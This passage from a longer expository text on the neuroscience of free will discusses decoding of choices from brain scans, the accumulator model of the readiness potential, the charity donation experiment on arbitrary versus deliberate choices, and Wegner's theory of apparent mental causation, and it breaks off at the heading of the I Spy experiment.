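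In response to the objection, the Berlin group reanalysed its participants' choices in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013). The previous choice predicted the next with 62–64% accuracy, and the sequences contained about 0.95 bits of uncertainty per choice, according to the summary in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014). Past choices therefore reduced the uncertainty by about 0.05 bits, slightly more than the brain scans did.

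Similar accuracies don't mean that the two predictions have the same source, however. Suppose the scan carried information only about the last choice, and the last choice predicted the next one 63% of the time. A classifier that identified the last choice with accuracy $q$ would then predict the next with accuracy

$$0.63q + 0.37(1-q).$$

Reaching 60% would require $q$ to be about 0.88. Scans taken many seconds after a choice would have to identify it more accurately than motor cortex activity identified a button press as it happened.

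Soon and colleagues also tested directly whether the early signal was left over from the previous choice. They trained the classifier on the same brain activity to identify the previous choice instead of the upcoming one. If the signal were a leftover, accuracy should have gone up. Instead, they found no information about the previous choice, and the prediction of the upcoming choice was significantly better. This makes a simple leftover unlikely.

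It is less effective against another suggestion by Lages and Jaworska, that the classifier detected an intention to switch buttons or to stay. They note that the researchers selected equal numbers of left and right presses from each person's trials before training the classifier. Suppose a person presses the right button 60% of the time, regardless of the previous press. Then 60% of the selected left presses follow a right press and are switches, but only 40% of the selected right presses are switches. Among those trials, a signal for switching would predict the next press with 60% accuracy without carrying any information about the previous one. To avoid this, Lages and Jaworska recommend analysing equal numbers of all four pairs of successive presses (left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right). If they are right, the early signal reflects people's attempts to be unpredictable, which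 is less surprising than a hidden decision. It would not be an artefact, though, because an intention to switch formed seconds ahead is still early brain activity that bears on the coming choice.

### A leaning or a settled choice

The review *Decoding and predicting intentions* (2011) concludes that a causal chain can begin outside awareness before a person decides. *Free Will and Neuroscience* goes further and describes an unconscious process that has already "decided" what to do. Haynes and his colleagues were more careful when they announced the 2008 result through the German science news service idw. They said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse a choice the brain had prepared.

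A goalkeeper who notices how a striker is standing might guess the side of a penalty correctly 60% of the time. The stance shows which way the striker is leaning, but the striker can still shoot the other way. The early brain signal may likewise be a bias that varies from press to press and makes one button somewhat more likely. But researchers could also get 60% accuracy if the brain had already settled the choice completely and the scanner's picture of it was noisy.

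If the choice is already settled, accuracy should approach 100% as recordings improve, whereas if it is only biased, accuracy should level off below that. So far there is little sign that better recordings raise accuracy much. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the button study with a more powerful scanner and predicted choices with 57% accuracy. According to Soon, the frontopolar patterns in that experiment became more stable as the decision approached, which fits better with a choice that is still forming. Using EEG, Jeay Bizot (2023) found preparatory activity a second or more before spontaneous presses but could not predict what people would choose until very close to the movement. This doesn't support an early settled choice, but it doesn't contradict the fMRI studies either, because EEG may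 miss the fine patterns that fMRI detects.

The red-light experiment of Schultze-Kraft and colleagues showed that people can still cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun. The equivalent test here would be to predict which button a person will press, ask them to press the other one, and see whether they can. But at 60% accuracy, the prediction would be wrong on four trials in ten, and on those trials the person would be asked to press the button they were going to press anyway.

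## The accumulator model of the readiness potential

Libet treated the start of the readiness potential as the start of the act. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that nothing has to start at that moment. In their model, a mild pressure to move keeps motor activity fairly close to a threshold, while random fluctuations carry it up and down. The decision occurs when the activity happens to cross the threshold, about 150 ms before the button press. The slow buildup of the readiness potential is what these fluctuations look like when researchers average only the stretches of recording that ended in a crossing.

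If the accumulator model is right, the early drift is not a decision, and the second premise of the argument from Libet's experiment does not hold for the readiness potential.

### A push, a leak and noise

Accumulator models come from research on perception. A driver who sees a vague shape in fog takes in a little evidence at each moment and brakes once the total is high enough. In Libet's task there is no evidence to take in, because no moment is better than another for pressing. Schurger and colleagues kept the running total and the threshold but replaced the evidence with a small constant input. It stands for the pressure of the situation, since participants know they are supposed to press once on every trial. (None of theirs ever waited more than 30 seconds.)

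Let $x$ be the running total. It starts each trial at zero and changes at each time step by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}.$$

Here $I$ is the constant input, which pushes $x$ up. The leak, $kx$, pulls $x$ back down, more strongly as $x$ rises. The last term adds noise, where $\xi$ is a new random number drawn at each step from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $c$ sets the size of the random changes. This term contains a square root because random changes partly cancel, so their combined spread grows with the square root of time. In the model, the decision to move occurs when $x$ first reaches the threshold $\beta$, which ends the trial.

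Schurger and colleagues fixed $c$ at 0.1 and $\Delta t$ at 0.001, or one millisecond. They then fitted the other three parameters to how long people waited before pressing, and got $I = 0.11$, $k = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.298$.

Without noise, $x$ would rise until the leak cancelled the push. That happens when $I = kx$, so the process settles at

$$\frac{I}{k} = \frac{0.11}{0.5} = 0.22,$$

which is below the threshold. It gets about 63% of the way there in 2 seconds and 92% of the way in 5. The push alone never produces a movement.

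The spread of the noise follows from a similar balance. Each step adds $c^2\Delta t$ to the variance of $x$, and the leak removes a fraction $2k\Delta t$ of whatever variance is already there. The two are equal when the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2k}} = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1}} = 0.1.$$

The threshold therefore lies

$$\frac{0.298 - 0.22}{0.1} = 0.78$$

standard deviations above the settling level. That is not far. If the process ran on without stopping at the threshold, it would spend about a fifth of its time above it, so once $x$ has risen, a crossing is never long in coming. If the threshold were twice as high, it would be 3.8 standard deviations up and the process would practically never reach it. If there were no push, $x$ would hover around zero, with the threshold 3 standard deviations away, and people would wait far longer than they do.

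Schurger and colleagues tested whether the same parameter values, chosen without using the readiness potential, would also reproduce it. Sixteen people had pressed a button with the thumb at moments of their own choosing, and fourteen of them showed a readiness potential. The researchers averaged many simulated trials backward from the threshold crossing, inverted the curve because the real drift is negative, and scaled it. The result closely matched the recorded drift from 3 seconds to 150 ms before the press, accounting for 96% of the variation in the curve. Nearby parameter values gave a worse match.

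It would be easy to make too much of this match.

In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) set the model's constant input to zero and lowered the threshold to compensate. The simulated curve still looked like a readiness potential, although the waiting times were wrong. Because the curve's shape is easy to reproduce, it is weak evidence about the details of the underlying process.

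### Why noise averages to a ramp

The shape comes from two facts. At a crossing, $x$ is by definition at the threshold, which is higher than its usual level. And $x$ changes gradually, so it was probably somewhat high a second before the crossing and a little high a second before that.

For the model's fluctuations this can be made exact. Suppose $x$ has been running long enough to settle, and take every moment at which it is at the threshold. From then on, the leak pulls it back toward 0.22, and on average the excess shrinks by a factor of $e^{-ks}$ over $s$ seconds. Settled noise of this kind has the same statistics whether it runs forward or backward, so the average path into those moments is the mirror image of the average path out:

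$$\bar{x}(-s) = 0.22 + 0.078\,e^{-s/2}.$$

The average rises smoothly and at an increasing rate, from 0.231 four seconds before the threshold crossing to 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before and 0.298 at the crossing, though no single trial has to show this pattern. Averaging the same fluctuations around randomly chosen moments gives a flat line at 0.22.

The full model counts only the first crossing in each trial and starts from zero, so its average is lower and gets steeper near the end, but the climb has the same cause.

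An exponential curve has no starting point, so its apparent onset depends on the definition used. Defining the onset as the moment when the curve reaches a tenth of its final height puts it 4.6 seconds before the threshold, while using half the final height puts it at 1.4 seconds. Libet's onsets also moved with the definition, by almost a quarter of a second in his type III series. If the model is right, no better definition would have helped, because no event in the process marks the onset.

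The model also closes Libet's gap. In this experiment the average W time was 152 ms before the press, and Schurger and colleagues place the crossing at about 150 ms. They suggest that people do not report an earlier urge because they have not yet decided. The agreement is suggestive, but it depends on a clock method whose results vary between laboratories. Schurger and colleagues had other reasons for choosing 150 ms, since at about that time the difference between the two sides of the brain grows fastest and the pathway from the motor cortex to the muscles becomes more excitable. They also allow that a person could still stop the movement after the crossing.

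The 2021 review by Schurger, Hu and colleagues, *What is the readiness potential?*, turns the model into a general reinterpretation of the readiness potential. It contrasts early-decision accounts, in which the drift follows from a decision the brain has already made, with late-decision accounts, in which the drift comes before the decision and only makes it more likely. It also presents the accumulator as a single mechanism for choices with and without reasons, with evidence driving the total to the threshold in the first case and noise in the second.

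### A click at a random moment

If the fluctuations go on all the time, they should affect what people do even when they are not about to move. Schurger and colleagues tested this with a second task, called *Libetus interruptus*. Fifteen people did Libet's task again for 150 trials, but now a click could sound at any moment, and they had to press as fast as possible when they heard it. If motor activity was already close to the threshold when the click sounded, the response should be quick. So the fastest responses should follow a negative drift that began well before the click.

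In the thirteen people whose EEG the researchers analysed, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative on the fastest third of trials than on the slowest third. The participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not know when it would come.

To exclude trials in which participants were about to press anyway, the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" whenever the click caught them about to move. They dropped those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast and slow responses were spread evenly over the trial, which is evidence against the idea that the fast ones occurred because people grow readier as a trial goes on. It is harder to rule out that people unconsciously prepare to move several times per trial and usually let the preparation lapse. Schurger and colleagues reply that this is their own view with "preparation" in place of "fluctuation".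 That seems fair, since a preparation that usually lapses is no more a decision than a fluctuation is.

They also cautioned that the result shows the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity but does not prove that it does.

### Classifiers and the same selection

Classifiers, like averaging, go wrong when every recording ends in a movement. *Predict or classify* (Rusconi and Valleriani, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary walker in a narrow room who steps left or right at random. Each end wall has a lamp with a button, which the walker presses on reaching the wall. The lamps have power only at rare, random moments, so most presses do nothing. When a lamp lights, the researchers save the walker's preceding steps as a "left" or "right" trial.

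Suppose the room has ten positions. A walker who is at the left wall when the lamp lights must have been in the left half of the room four steps earlier, because there was no time to get there from the right half. A classifier given the position four steps before each flash will therefore sort the trials perfectly. But someone who sees the walker in the left half at an arbitrary moment can't say which lamp will light next, because power comes so rarely that the walker will have wandered all over the room by then. The classifier succeeds because it is given only moments that came just before a flash.

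The more slowly the walker moves, the earlier its position provides information about the flash. If the walker could jump to any position in one step, its position just before the flash would provide none.

The brain-scanning studies of left and right presses aligned their recordings to the decision in this way, so part of their 7-second lead may reflect how slowly the brain signal changes. The analogy is limited because flashes in the imaginary room are so rare that the present position has no bearing on the next one. People in the scanner pressed about 22 seconds into a trial, so a slow signal might still have some real bearing on a choice 7 seconds away. Rusconi and Valleriani show that accurate sorting after the fact is not necessarily prediction, but how much the scans could predict remains an open question.

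A related problem affects Fried and colleagues' single-neuron classifier, which compared activity shortly before the W time with activity a second or two earlier in the same trial. The accumulator's output also differs between those two times, because the researchers selected trials in which it ends at the threshold. The comparison doesn't include stretches of waiting that end without a movement.

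In a recent experiment, released as a preprint, fifteen people looked through a slideshow of nature photographs. On some trials they pressed a button to move on whenever they liked, and on others the picture changed automatically after a delay matched to their own habits. The usual early ramp appeared before the presses, but a classifier could barely tell a coming press from a coming automatic change until about 100 ms beforehand. Comparing the same recordings with an earlier part of the same trial, as is usual, made the classifier seem to succeed much sooner, even with simulated data that contained no signal. The classifier did very well around the press itself, so its poor earlier performance was not simply due to a weak classifier, though a signal that cannot be decoded from the scalp may still be present in the brain.

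### A rival in which the start settles everything

Bogler and colleagues object that a model with the opposite implication fits the same data about as well. In the linear ballistic accumulator, chance enters only once, at the start of the trial, when it sets a starting level $x_0$ and a rate of climb $v$. After that the total rises in a straight line, and the waiting time is

$$T = \frac{\beta - x_0}{v}.$$

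With the model's threshold of 6,000, a trial that starts at 2,000 and climbs by 1 per step takes 4,000 steps, and one that starts at the same value and climbs by 2 takes 2,000. Anyone who knew a trial's starting value and rate of climb could predict when the press would occur.

This model produces a realistic spread of waiting times and, after scaling, a realistic readiness potential. It also predicts the click result, because a line closer to the threshold has less far to climb. So neither the drift nor the click experiment can show that the decision comes late.

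The rival model also needs adjusting. Bogler and colleagues draw its rate of climb from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About three in ten draws are negative, and those trials never end in a press. In *Probing for intentions: The early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of motor preparation*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) simulated the model, changing that distribution and adding a delay of 2.5 seconds to get a better curve.

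Bogler and colleagues' other main objection is that the accumulator's rise comes mostly from the push, although descriptions of the model, including the 2021 review, tend to present spontaneous action as driven by noise. Leaving the leak aside, the push contributes $0.11t$ over $t$ seconds, while the noise typically contributes $0.1\sqrt{t}$ in one direction or the other. The two are about equal after one second, but after nine the push has added 0.99 and the noise about 0.3 either way. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the push had added 0.7 on average by the time of the crossing, and the noise's contribution averaged zero. In long trials, the noise had mostly held the total down.

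In 52.7% of the simulated trials, the crossing came within the first 5 seconds, while the average was still rising. The model therefore does not first climb to a plateau and then stay there until a random fluctuation pushes it over the threshold, although the paper's wording suggests that it does.

These corrections seem right, but they matter less than they might appear to. The push is the same on every trial, so it explains why people press at all within 20 seconds or so, but not why they press after 6 seconds on one trial and 11 on the next. Only the noise explains that difference, and Libet's experiment was about the timing of the press. Bogler and colleagues suggest that the push might be the gradual build-up of an intention to move. If so, it begins when the trial does, and it seems much like the intention that participants consciously formed when they agreed to the instructions.

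Their remaining complaint, that nobody has measured the fluctuations on single trials, is harder to answer. The fluctuations are part of the model, and researchers infer them from averages. "Noise" here also means only what the model leaves unexplained, and it may have definite causes.

Recordings from animals have not settled the question. In 2014 Murakami and colleagues recorded from rats that could give up waiting for a large reward and take a small one. Some neurons' firing rose to a fixed level just as the rat gave up, while others fired at a rate that reflected how long it would wait. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, interprets the first group as the output of an accumulator and the second as its input. Bogler and colleagues reply that most of the informative activity came around or even before the start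 of the trial, which fits an early decision better.

The same paper by Schurger revises the model. Real brain noise drifts, with each moment resembling the last, whereas the noise in the 2012 model was independent from moment to moment. With drifting noise, the readiness potential could reflect the accumulator's input instead of its running total. The revised model predicted that long waits would produce a differently shaped drift and earlier W times than short waits, and Schurger found both in the 2012 recordings. However, the new parameters ($I = 0.1$, $k = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1256$) put the settling level at 0.167, above the threshold, so the push alone would now trigger a movement. Gavenas and colleagues also looked for the difference between long and short waits in their own data and did not find it.

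### Brain activity that becomes more uniform

The average drift doesn't show how much individual trials differ. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, examined those differences in a task that also gave people a reason to act. Participants waited for a cloud of randomly moving dots to start moving together to the left or right, and earned two pence for reporting the direction correctly. The wait could last up to a minute, but they could skip it at any time by pressing both keys, which earned them one penny. In other blocks, they could skip only when a cross on the screen turned red, which the researchers timed to match each person's earlier skips.

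In the 22 people the researchers analysed, the EEG varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached. From about 1.5 seconds before the skip, this variability fell more for free skips than for cued ones. Part of the fall is an artefact, because the researchers set every recording to zero at the moment of the press, which forced the trials to converge there. But they did this for both kinds of skip, so it does not explain the greater fall before free skips.

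If the brain goes through the same preparation before every free act, its activity should become more uniform across trials, so the finding fits that older view. The accumulator model also predicts some convergence, because every trial has to reach the same threshold. But to reproduce enough of it, Khalighinejad and colleagues had to let the noise change during the trial. In the best fit, the noise shrank before free skips and grew slightly before cued ones. Although they had fitted the model only to the average drift, it predicted how much more each person's trials would converge before free skips than before cued ones, with a correlation of 0.90 between predicted and observed values.

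The accumulator model can still explain these results if it also assumes that some process consistently reduces the noise a second or more before a free act. This assumption partly supports the older view, because such a process looks rather like preparation, as the researchers acknowledge, though it need not be a decision. All of these recordings ended in a skip, so they cannot show how often the same reduction occurs without one. The researchers doubt that this happens much, because a brain rhythm that weakens before movement showed no sign of earlier, abandoned attempts.

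### Asking people whether they were preparing

People might be able to feel the early drift even if it is not a decision. In some earlier experiments, researchers interrupted people at random and found a drift before the interruption only when people said they had been preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that these experiments included trials in which the movement could no longer be stopped.

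Researchers asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, the students had to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. Any press within 200 ms of the tone counted as a failure to stop. The researchers analysed the EEG of the 20 students who showed a readiness potential. In the trials with a tone, students said they had been preparing to move in 27%, said they had not in 40%, failed to stop in 24%, and were unsure in the rest.

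A clear drift preceded the tone when people failed to stop. When they did stop, the voltage in the last 250 ms before the tone was the same whether they went on to say yes or no. The data were about eleven times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. When the researchers included the failures to stop in the "yes" trials again, the drift reappeared, which probably explains the earlier results. People said yes more often the later the tone came, so their answers were not arbitrary.

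Gavenas and colleagues then simulated several models to see which would produce the same voltage before "yes" and "no" answers. The 2012 accumulator model did, provided that people based their answers on the direction their activity took in the 200 ms *after* the tone. The ballistic model did not, and neither did a model in which an unconscious decision sets off a steady rise. Whether the total rises or falls next depends little on its recent values in the accumulator model, but entirely on them in the ballistic model.

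This is the best evidence so far for choosing between the models, but it depends on people's answers drawing on the same process as the readiness potential. When the simulated answers were random, every model passed. People may have based their answers on something else, as hinted by a rhythm over the motor cortex that was weaker before "yes" than before "no". The waits were also short, averaging about 4 seconds. In 2012, Schurger and colleagues had discounted earlier interruption experiments because their waits were no longer than the drift can last, and that concern applies here too, though less strongly.

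Libet's defenders could easily accept the main result. He held that the brain starts the act before the person is aware of it, so he would not have expected people to report the early drift. The result casts more doubt on the idea that the drift marks the start of a conscious intention, and on the early awareness times that Matsuhashi and Hallett obtained with beeps. Gavenas and colleagues point out that if people take 300 ms to check whether they are preparing, that method will date the intention 300 ms too early. The beep may also prompt a check that would not otherwise have happened, in which case the person was not aware of an intention until the beep sounded.

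## The donation experiment on arbitrary and deliberate choices

In the accumulator model, random fluctuations determine when a person moves because one moment is as good as another. If the person has a reason to prefer one option, the fluctuations should matter less, and the readiness potential should shrink or disappear. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this prediction with donations to charity. They also wanted to know whether Libet's result applies to choices that people are praised or blamed for. People usually make those choices for reasons, unlike the choice of when to flick a wrist.

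### Choosing a charity or just pressing a key

Maoz and colleagues recruited 20 Caltech students and Pasadena residents who supported social causes, volunteered, donated or voted, so that the choices would matter to them. Each participant first rated 50 real non-profit organisations from 1 to 7, according to how much they would like to give each one $1,000. Twenty were uncontroversial, such as the Cancer Research Institute. The other thirty came in pairs from opposite sides of public disputes over issues such as guns and abortion. Participants had no time limit and could read the organisations' websites.

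In each of the 360 trials that followed, descriptions of two causes appeared on the left and right of a screen. Participants pressed a key with the left or right index finger as soon as they had decided. In deliberate blocks, they chose which organisation should get $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both organisations would get $500 whichever key they pressed, and participants were urged not to choose by preference. The display and the finger movements were the same in both, so a difference in brain activity should come from the type of decision.

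The money was real, though a lottery determined which choices paid out. One choice per participant earned its organisation $20, and one participant's organisation then received the full $1,000. If an arbitrary trial won, the two organisations split the money. Participants also answered occasional memory questions, worth 50 cents each, and got about 93% right. These questions gave them a reason to read the descriptions even when their choice made no difference.

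Half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. Difficulty should affect people only if they are weighing the options, so it provided a check on whether they followed the instructions.

| Type of choice | Average time to press | Chose the higher-rated organisation | Bayes factor for a readiness potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, easy pair | 0.98 s | 54% | 1,016 |
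| Arbitrary, hard pair | 1.00 s | 49% | 307 |
| Deliberate, easy pair | 2.13 s | 99% | 0.97 |
| Deliberate, hard pair | 2.52 s | 83% | 0.47 |

When the choice counted, people took 0.39 seconds longer to decide on hard pairs than on easy ones. In arbitrary blocks, where the choice did not count, difficulty made almost no difference to their speed, and they chose the organisation they preferred only about half the time.

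### The drift before each kind of press

Maoz and colleagues analysed the EEG of 18 people after excluding two others, one for a poor recording and one for unusually slow responses. The average voltage at the top of the head in the last half-second before the press differed between arbitrary and deliberate choices (p = 0.003). A clear readiness potential preceded arbitrary presses for both easy and hard pairs, but the voltage before deliberate presses did not differ significantly from zero.

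A result that isn't significant may only mean that the experiment was too small, so the table includes Bayes factors. These measure how many times more probable the data are if there is a readiness potential than if there is none. By convention, a value above 3 supports a readiness potential, a value below a third supports its absence, and anything between is inconclusive. Both values for deliberate choices are inconclusive, and the 0.97 for easy pairs means the data are about equally probable either way.

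The slope of the voltage over the last second is better evidence, because it does not depend on which stretch of the recording the researchers treat as zero. The average slope was −1.9 before arbitrary presses and −0.28 before deliberate ones. The Bayes factors for a slope before deliberate presses were 0.31 for easy pairs and 0.09 for hard pairs, both in favour of no slope. Of the 18 people, 14 had a significant downward slope before arbitrary presses and 5 had one before deliberate presses.

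The lateralised readiness potential, a more specific sign of preparing to move one hand, was much the same for both types of choice. People apparently prepared a hand movement in both cases, so the readiness potential can't simply reflect that preparation.

### Noise in one region, values in another

To explain the difference, Maoz and colleagues gave the accumulator model two parts. One represents the SMA, the movement-planning area beneath the electrode at the top of the head. The other, which they call Region X, weighs the values of the options. They did not specify its location. Each part has two running totals that race each other, one for the higher-rated organisation and one for the lower-rated.

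In an arbitrary choice, the first total to reach the threshold in the SMA determines the press. In a deliberate choice, the race in Region X determines it, while the totals in the SMA keep changing but have no threshold.

The researchers fitted the model to people's response times and choices, and the fitted values show how much work the noise does. With a push $I$, a leak $k$ and a threshold $\beta$, a total without any noise would reach the threshold after

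$$t = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1 - \frac{k\beta}{I}\right)$$

seconds, provided the push is strong enough to get it there. For the preferred organisation in an easy deliberate choice, $I = 0.23$, $k = 0.52$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which gives 2.18 seconds. People took 2.13 seconds on average, so the push accounts for nearly all of the timing. For an easy arbitrary choice, the push and leak are almost the same (0.24 and 0.53) and give 2.05 seconds, but people pressed after 0.98. The noise in that fit is nearly three times as large, and it gets a total to the threshold in about half the time.

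The push toward the less-liked organisation is 0.06 in the easy deliberate choice and 0.21 in the easy arbitrary one, which makes the outcome of the arbitrary race close to random. In hard deliberate choices, the push alone would take about 4 seconds to produce a decision, but people took 2.52 seconds, so noise also contributes to deliberate choices when the options are close.

In an arbitrary choice, the crossing happens in the SMA, and averaging the SMA's activity backward from that point gives the curve of a readiness potential, as in the original model. In a deliberate choice, the crossing happens in Region X. The SMA's noise is then as likely to be low as high, so it averages out and leaves only a slight slope from the push. The simulated curves showed this difference. The researchers fitted the model to response times and choices, not to the shape of the readiness potential, but they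 did use the EEG for one setting. On deliberate trials, they made the SMA's push 1.45 times weaker than Region X's, a ratio they took from the recordings of arbitrary choices.

But the difference depends on the assumption that the SMA has no threshold on deliberate trials. Boris Burle, who reviewed an earlier draft of the paper by Maoz and colleagues for eLife, asked in his published comments why the SMA should accumulate toward a decision in one condition and not in the other. He called that part of the model a bit too "magic". The final version still sets the threshold to infinity and gives no mechanism for this.

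The model also includes an early build-up before deliberate choices. If researchers recorded only from Region X and averaged the signal backward from the crossings there, they would see a ramp. So even if the model is exactly right, the missing drift at the top of the head does not mean that no brain activity leads up to deliberate choices.

### Slower presses and other explanations

Deliberate presses took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones. Redmond O'Connell, who edited and reviewed the paper, suggested that the readiness potential might build more slowly when a decision takes longer, which would make it look flatter just before the press. Maoz and colleagues responded by comparing each person's faster deliberate trials with the same person's slower arbitrary trials, which cut the difference in response time to 0.23 seconds. The voltages still differed (p = 0.004), and the deliberate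 trials still showed no significant drift (p = 0.14).

That is a good control, though it doesn't remove the concern completely. The researchers found no reliable relation across people between the remaining difference in time and the difference in voltage, but the estimate was imprecise, and its confidence interval (−0.2 to 2.73) only just included zero.

Burle raised another timing problem. The descriptions produced their own slow negative shift in voltage, starting about 650 ms after they appeared and peaking near the average time of an arbitrary press. This shift would add to the apparent drift before arbitrary presses but end before most deliberate ones. It was at most about 1 microvolt, whereas the readiness potential reached about 2.5, so it may account for part of the difference but not all. Burle later agreed that the drift was not only a response to the descriptions.

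O'Connell also pointed out that people in arbitrary blocks could pick a key before they saw the descriptions of the causes. The drift was detectable for about 1.2 seconds before the press, but the descriptions appeared only about one second before it on average, so on many trials the drift must have begun before there was anything to read. Maoz and colleagues replied that activity before the descriptions appeared was stronger only for easy arbitrary pairs, and participants could not have known that a pair was easy before seeing it. That difference is therefore probably due to chance, but this does not show that people waited for the descriptions before choosing a key.

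Several technical explanations for the difference between arbitrary and deliberate choices had less support. Burle thought the filter used to clean the EEG, which removes slow changes, might have removed a slow readiness potential. With a much gentler filter, which left usable data from 14 people, the difference remained (p = 0.039) and deliberate presses still showed no drift. O'Connell's laboratory had found a positive voltage that builds up as people make perceptual decisions. This voltage could cancel out a negative drift, but a reanalysis designed to separate overlapping signals found no sign of either signal. Eye movements also did not explain the difference.

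O'Connell advised the researchers to describe the readiness potential before deliberate choices as greatly reduced instead of absent. In the published paper, they prefer "absent" but accept that the weaker description may be correct. The weaker description is safer because the Bayes factors were inconclusive and five people still had a slope.

### A later experiment with the opposite result

*A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarded and unrewarded choices in 50 people. Participants chose between two packages of virtual paint by squeezing a handgrip in the left or right hand. Each package contained a balloon and a token, and the paint went into buckets that could be worth money when full. In the easy version, only the balloons or only the tokens were worth anything. In the hard version, both were,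 so participants had to weigh them together. In the arbitrary version, none of the buckets were worth anything.

The researchers expected the readiness potential to be no larger before rewarded choices than before arbitrary ones, but it was larger. The slope was −1.81 before arbitrary choices, −2.52 before easy rewarded ones and −2.68 before hard rewarded ones. The evidence that reward made the slope steeper is modest, with Bayes factors of 2.1 for the easy choices and 3.2 for the hard ones. The evidence for some drift before the rewarded choices is much stronger, because both slopes were well below zero. Deliberate choices can therefore follow a readiness potential, regardless of the donation experiment's result.

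Pech and colleagues suggest that the two experiments disagree because their participants used handgrips, had to wait at least a second before responding, and earned money for themselves instead of a charity. Response times may also matter. Their participants took an average of 2.32 seconds to make arbitrary choices and 2.37 seconds to make easy rewarded ones. The large time gap found in the donation experiment had almost disappeared, and so had the reduction in the readiness potential. This makes O'Connell's concern about slow decisions harder to dismiss, although the matched trials in the donation experiment are still evidence against it.

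The readiness potential might also have been larger for rewarded choices because people squeezed harder, at about 35% of their range compared with 32%. Earlier research cited by Pech and colleagues links greater effort to a larger readiness potential. Maoz and colleagues had kept the movement constant by using keys, but the handgrips allowed its force to vary.

Three other experiments, which Pech and colleagues summarise, found no significant difference in either direction. In one, people played a game to save an animated whale or a control game with no such goal. In another, people gave moral judgments after hearing, falsely, that criminal courts would use them, or that nobody would. In the third, two people jumped from 192 metres on a bungee cord, or from one metre. The studies' statistical methods could not show that the potentials were the same, and the studies may have been too small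 to detect a difference.

### From wrist movements to choices made for reasons

Libet's argument depends on when people become aware of wanting to move, which neither the donation experiment nor the paint experiment measured. Maoz and colleagues left out Libet's clock because watching it changes the size of the readiness potential and because people may work out their W time from the movement afterwards. Their result therefore cannot show whether people were conscious of a decision to donate before their brains had settled it.

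O'Connell made much the same objection. Other signals, including those for preparing a hand and for accumulating evidence, also precede people's reports of their decisions, so the absence of one signal is little evidence of when conscious thought contributes. Burle added that activity in Region X might begin before the person is aware of it. Maoz and colleagues accept that they have no positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger role in deliberate choices. They also expect other brain activity to precede such choices, since decisions depend on the brain.

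The donation result counts against treating the readiness potential as a general sign that the brain has decided. If it were one, it should have preceded the donations at least as clearly as the meaningless presses. Anyone who wants to apply Libet's result to choices made for reasons now has to show that it holds for them. The paint experiment had the opposite result, but it supports the same demand because its signal also varied with what was at stake. In 1983 Libet and colleagues limited their claim to spontaneous acts without deliberation. But Maoz and colleagues cite Libet's 1985 paper for the broader view that the readiness potential reflects unconscious preparation before any kind of decision, which the donation result also counts against.

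The donation choices were also only a modest example of deliberation, because people had already studied and rated both causes before choosing between them. Maoz and colleagues argue that nobody could have memorised the right response to all 1,225 possible pairs, and that a memorised response would not have been slower for hard pairs. But a person only needed to remember roughly how much they liked each of the 50 organisations. Much of the weighing may have taken place in the rating session, which the EEG analysis did not cover.

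*Action fluency and conscious intention* lists four features that can make an action voluntary: the person is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing external immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. The paper notes that most experiments focus on one of these. Libet's flicks were spontaneous but had no purpose beyond the task. The donations did have a purpose, although they followed a prompt on a screen.

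People also make many important choices long before they act on them. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* gives the example of Peter, who decides to go to Paris and later takes the train from London. A recording of the two seconds before he boards would begin long after he had made up his mind.

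## Wegner's experiments on the feeling of willing

Daniel Wegner argued, most fully in his book *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), that feeling a decision to press a key move the finger is poor evidence that the decision did so. Many people would appeal to this feeling to answer Libet's argument. On Wegner's theory, people infer that their intentions cause their actions, much as they infer that one billiard ball has set another rolling, rather than sensing it directly. The theory does not depend on Libet's timing result, though Wegner cited that result in its favour.

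### A thought that comes first, fits and has no rival

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, ask readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. It occurs to you that a certain branch is about to move, and it moves. You look away, look back, think it will move again, and it does. You would soon feel that you were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. The thought of a movement comes to mind, the limb makes that movement, and people conclude that they willed it.

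The feeling would be spoiled if the branch moved before you thought of it, if something else moved instead (Wegner and Wheatley's example is a nearby chicken dropping to its knees), or if you noticed a lumberjack pushing the branch. So the thought has to come before the act, fit the act, and be its only apparent cause. Wegner and Wheatley call these conditions priority, consistency and exclusivity. According to Nahmias (2005), their theory holds that an unconscious mechanism uses these conditions to infer that the thought caused the act.

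The thought also has to come shortly before the act. Someone who imagines tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and does it days later at a dinner party would probably not feel that she had willed it. Wegner and Wheatley could only guess how long the gap can be. An ambiguous drawing of a cube seems to flip between two readings about every three seconds, which suggests that a thought stays in mind for about that long. Short-term memory lasts up to 30 seconds without rehearsal, which would allow a longer gap.

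In their model, a person would feel just as responsible for an act even if their thought didn't cause it. Unconscious processes produce the thought, other unconscious processes produce the act, and the two sets of processes may or may not be connected. The thought and the act could be related like day and night. Day always comes before night but doesn't cause it, because the earth's rotation produces both.

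### The I Spy experiment

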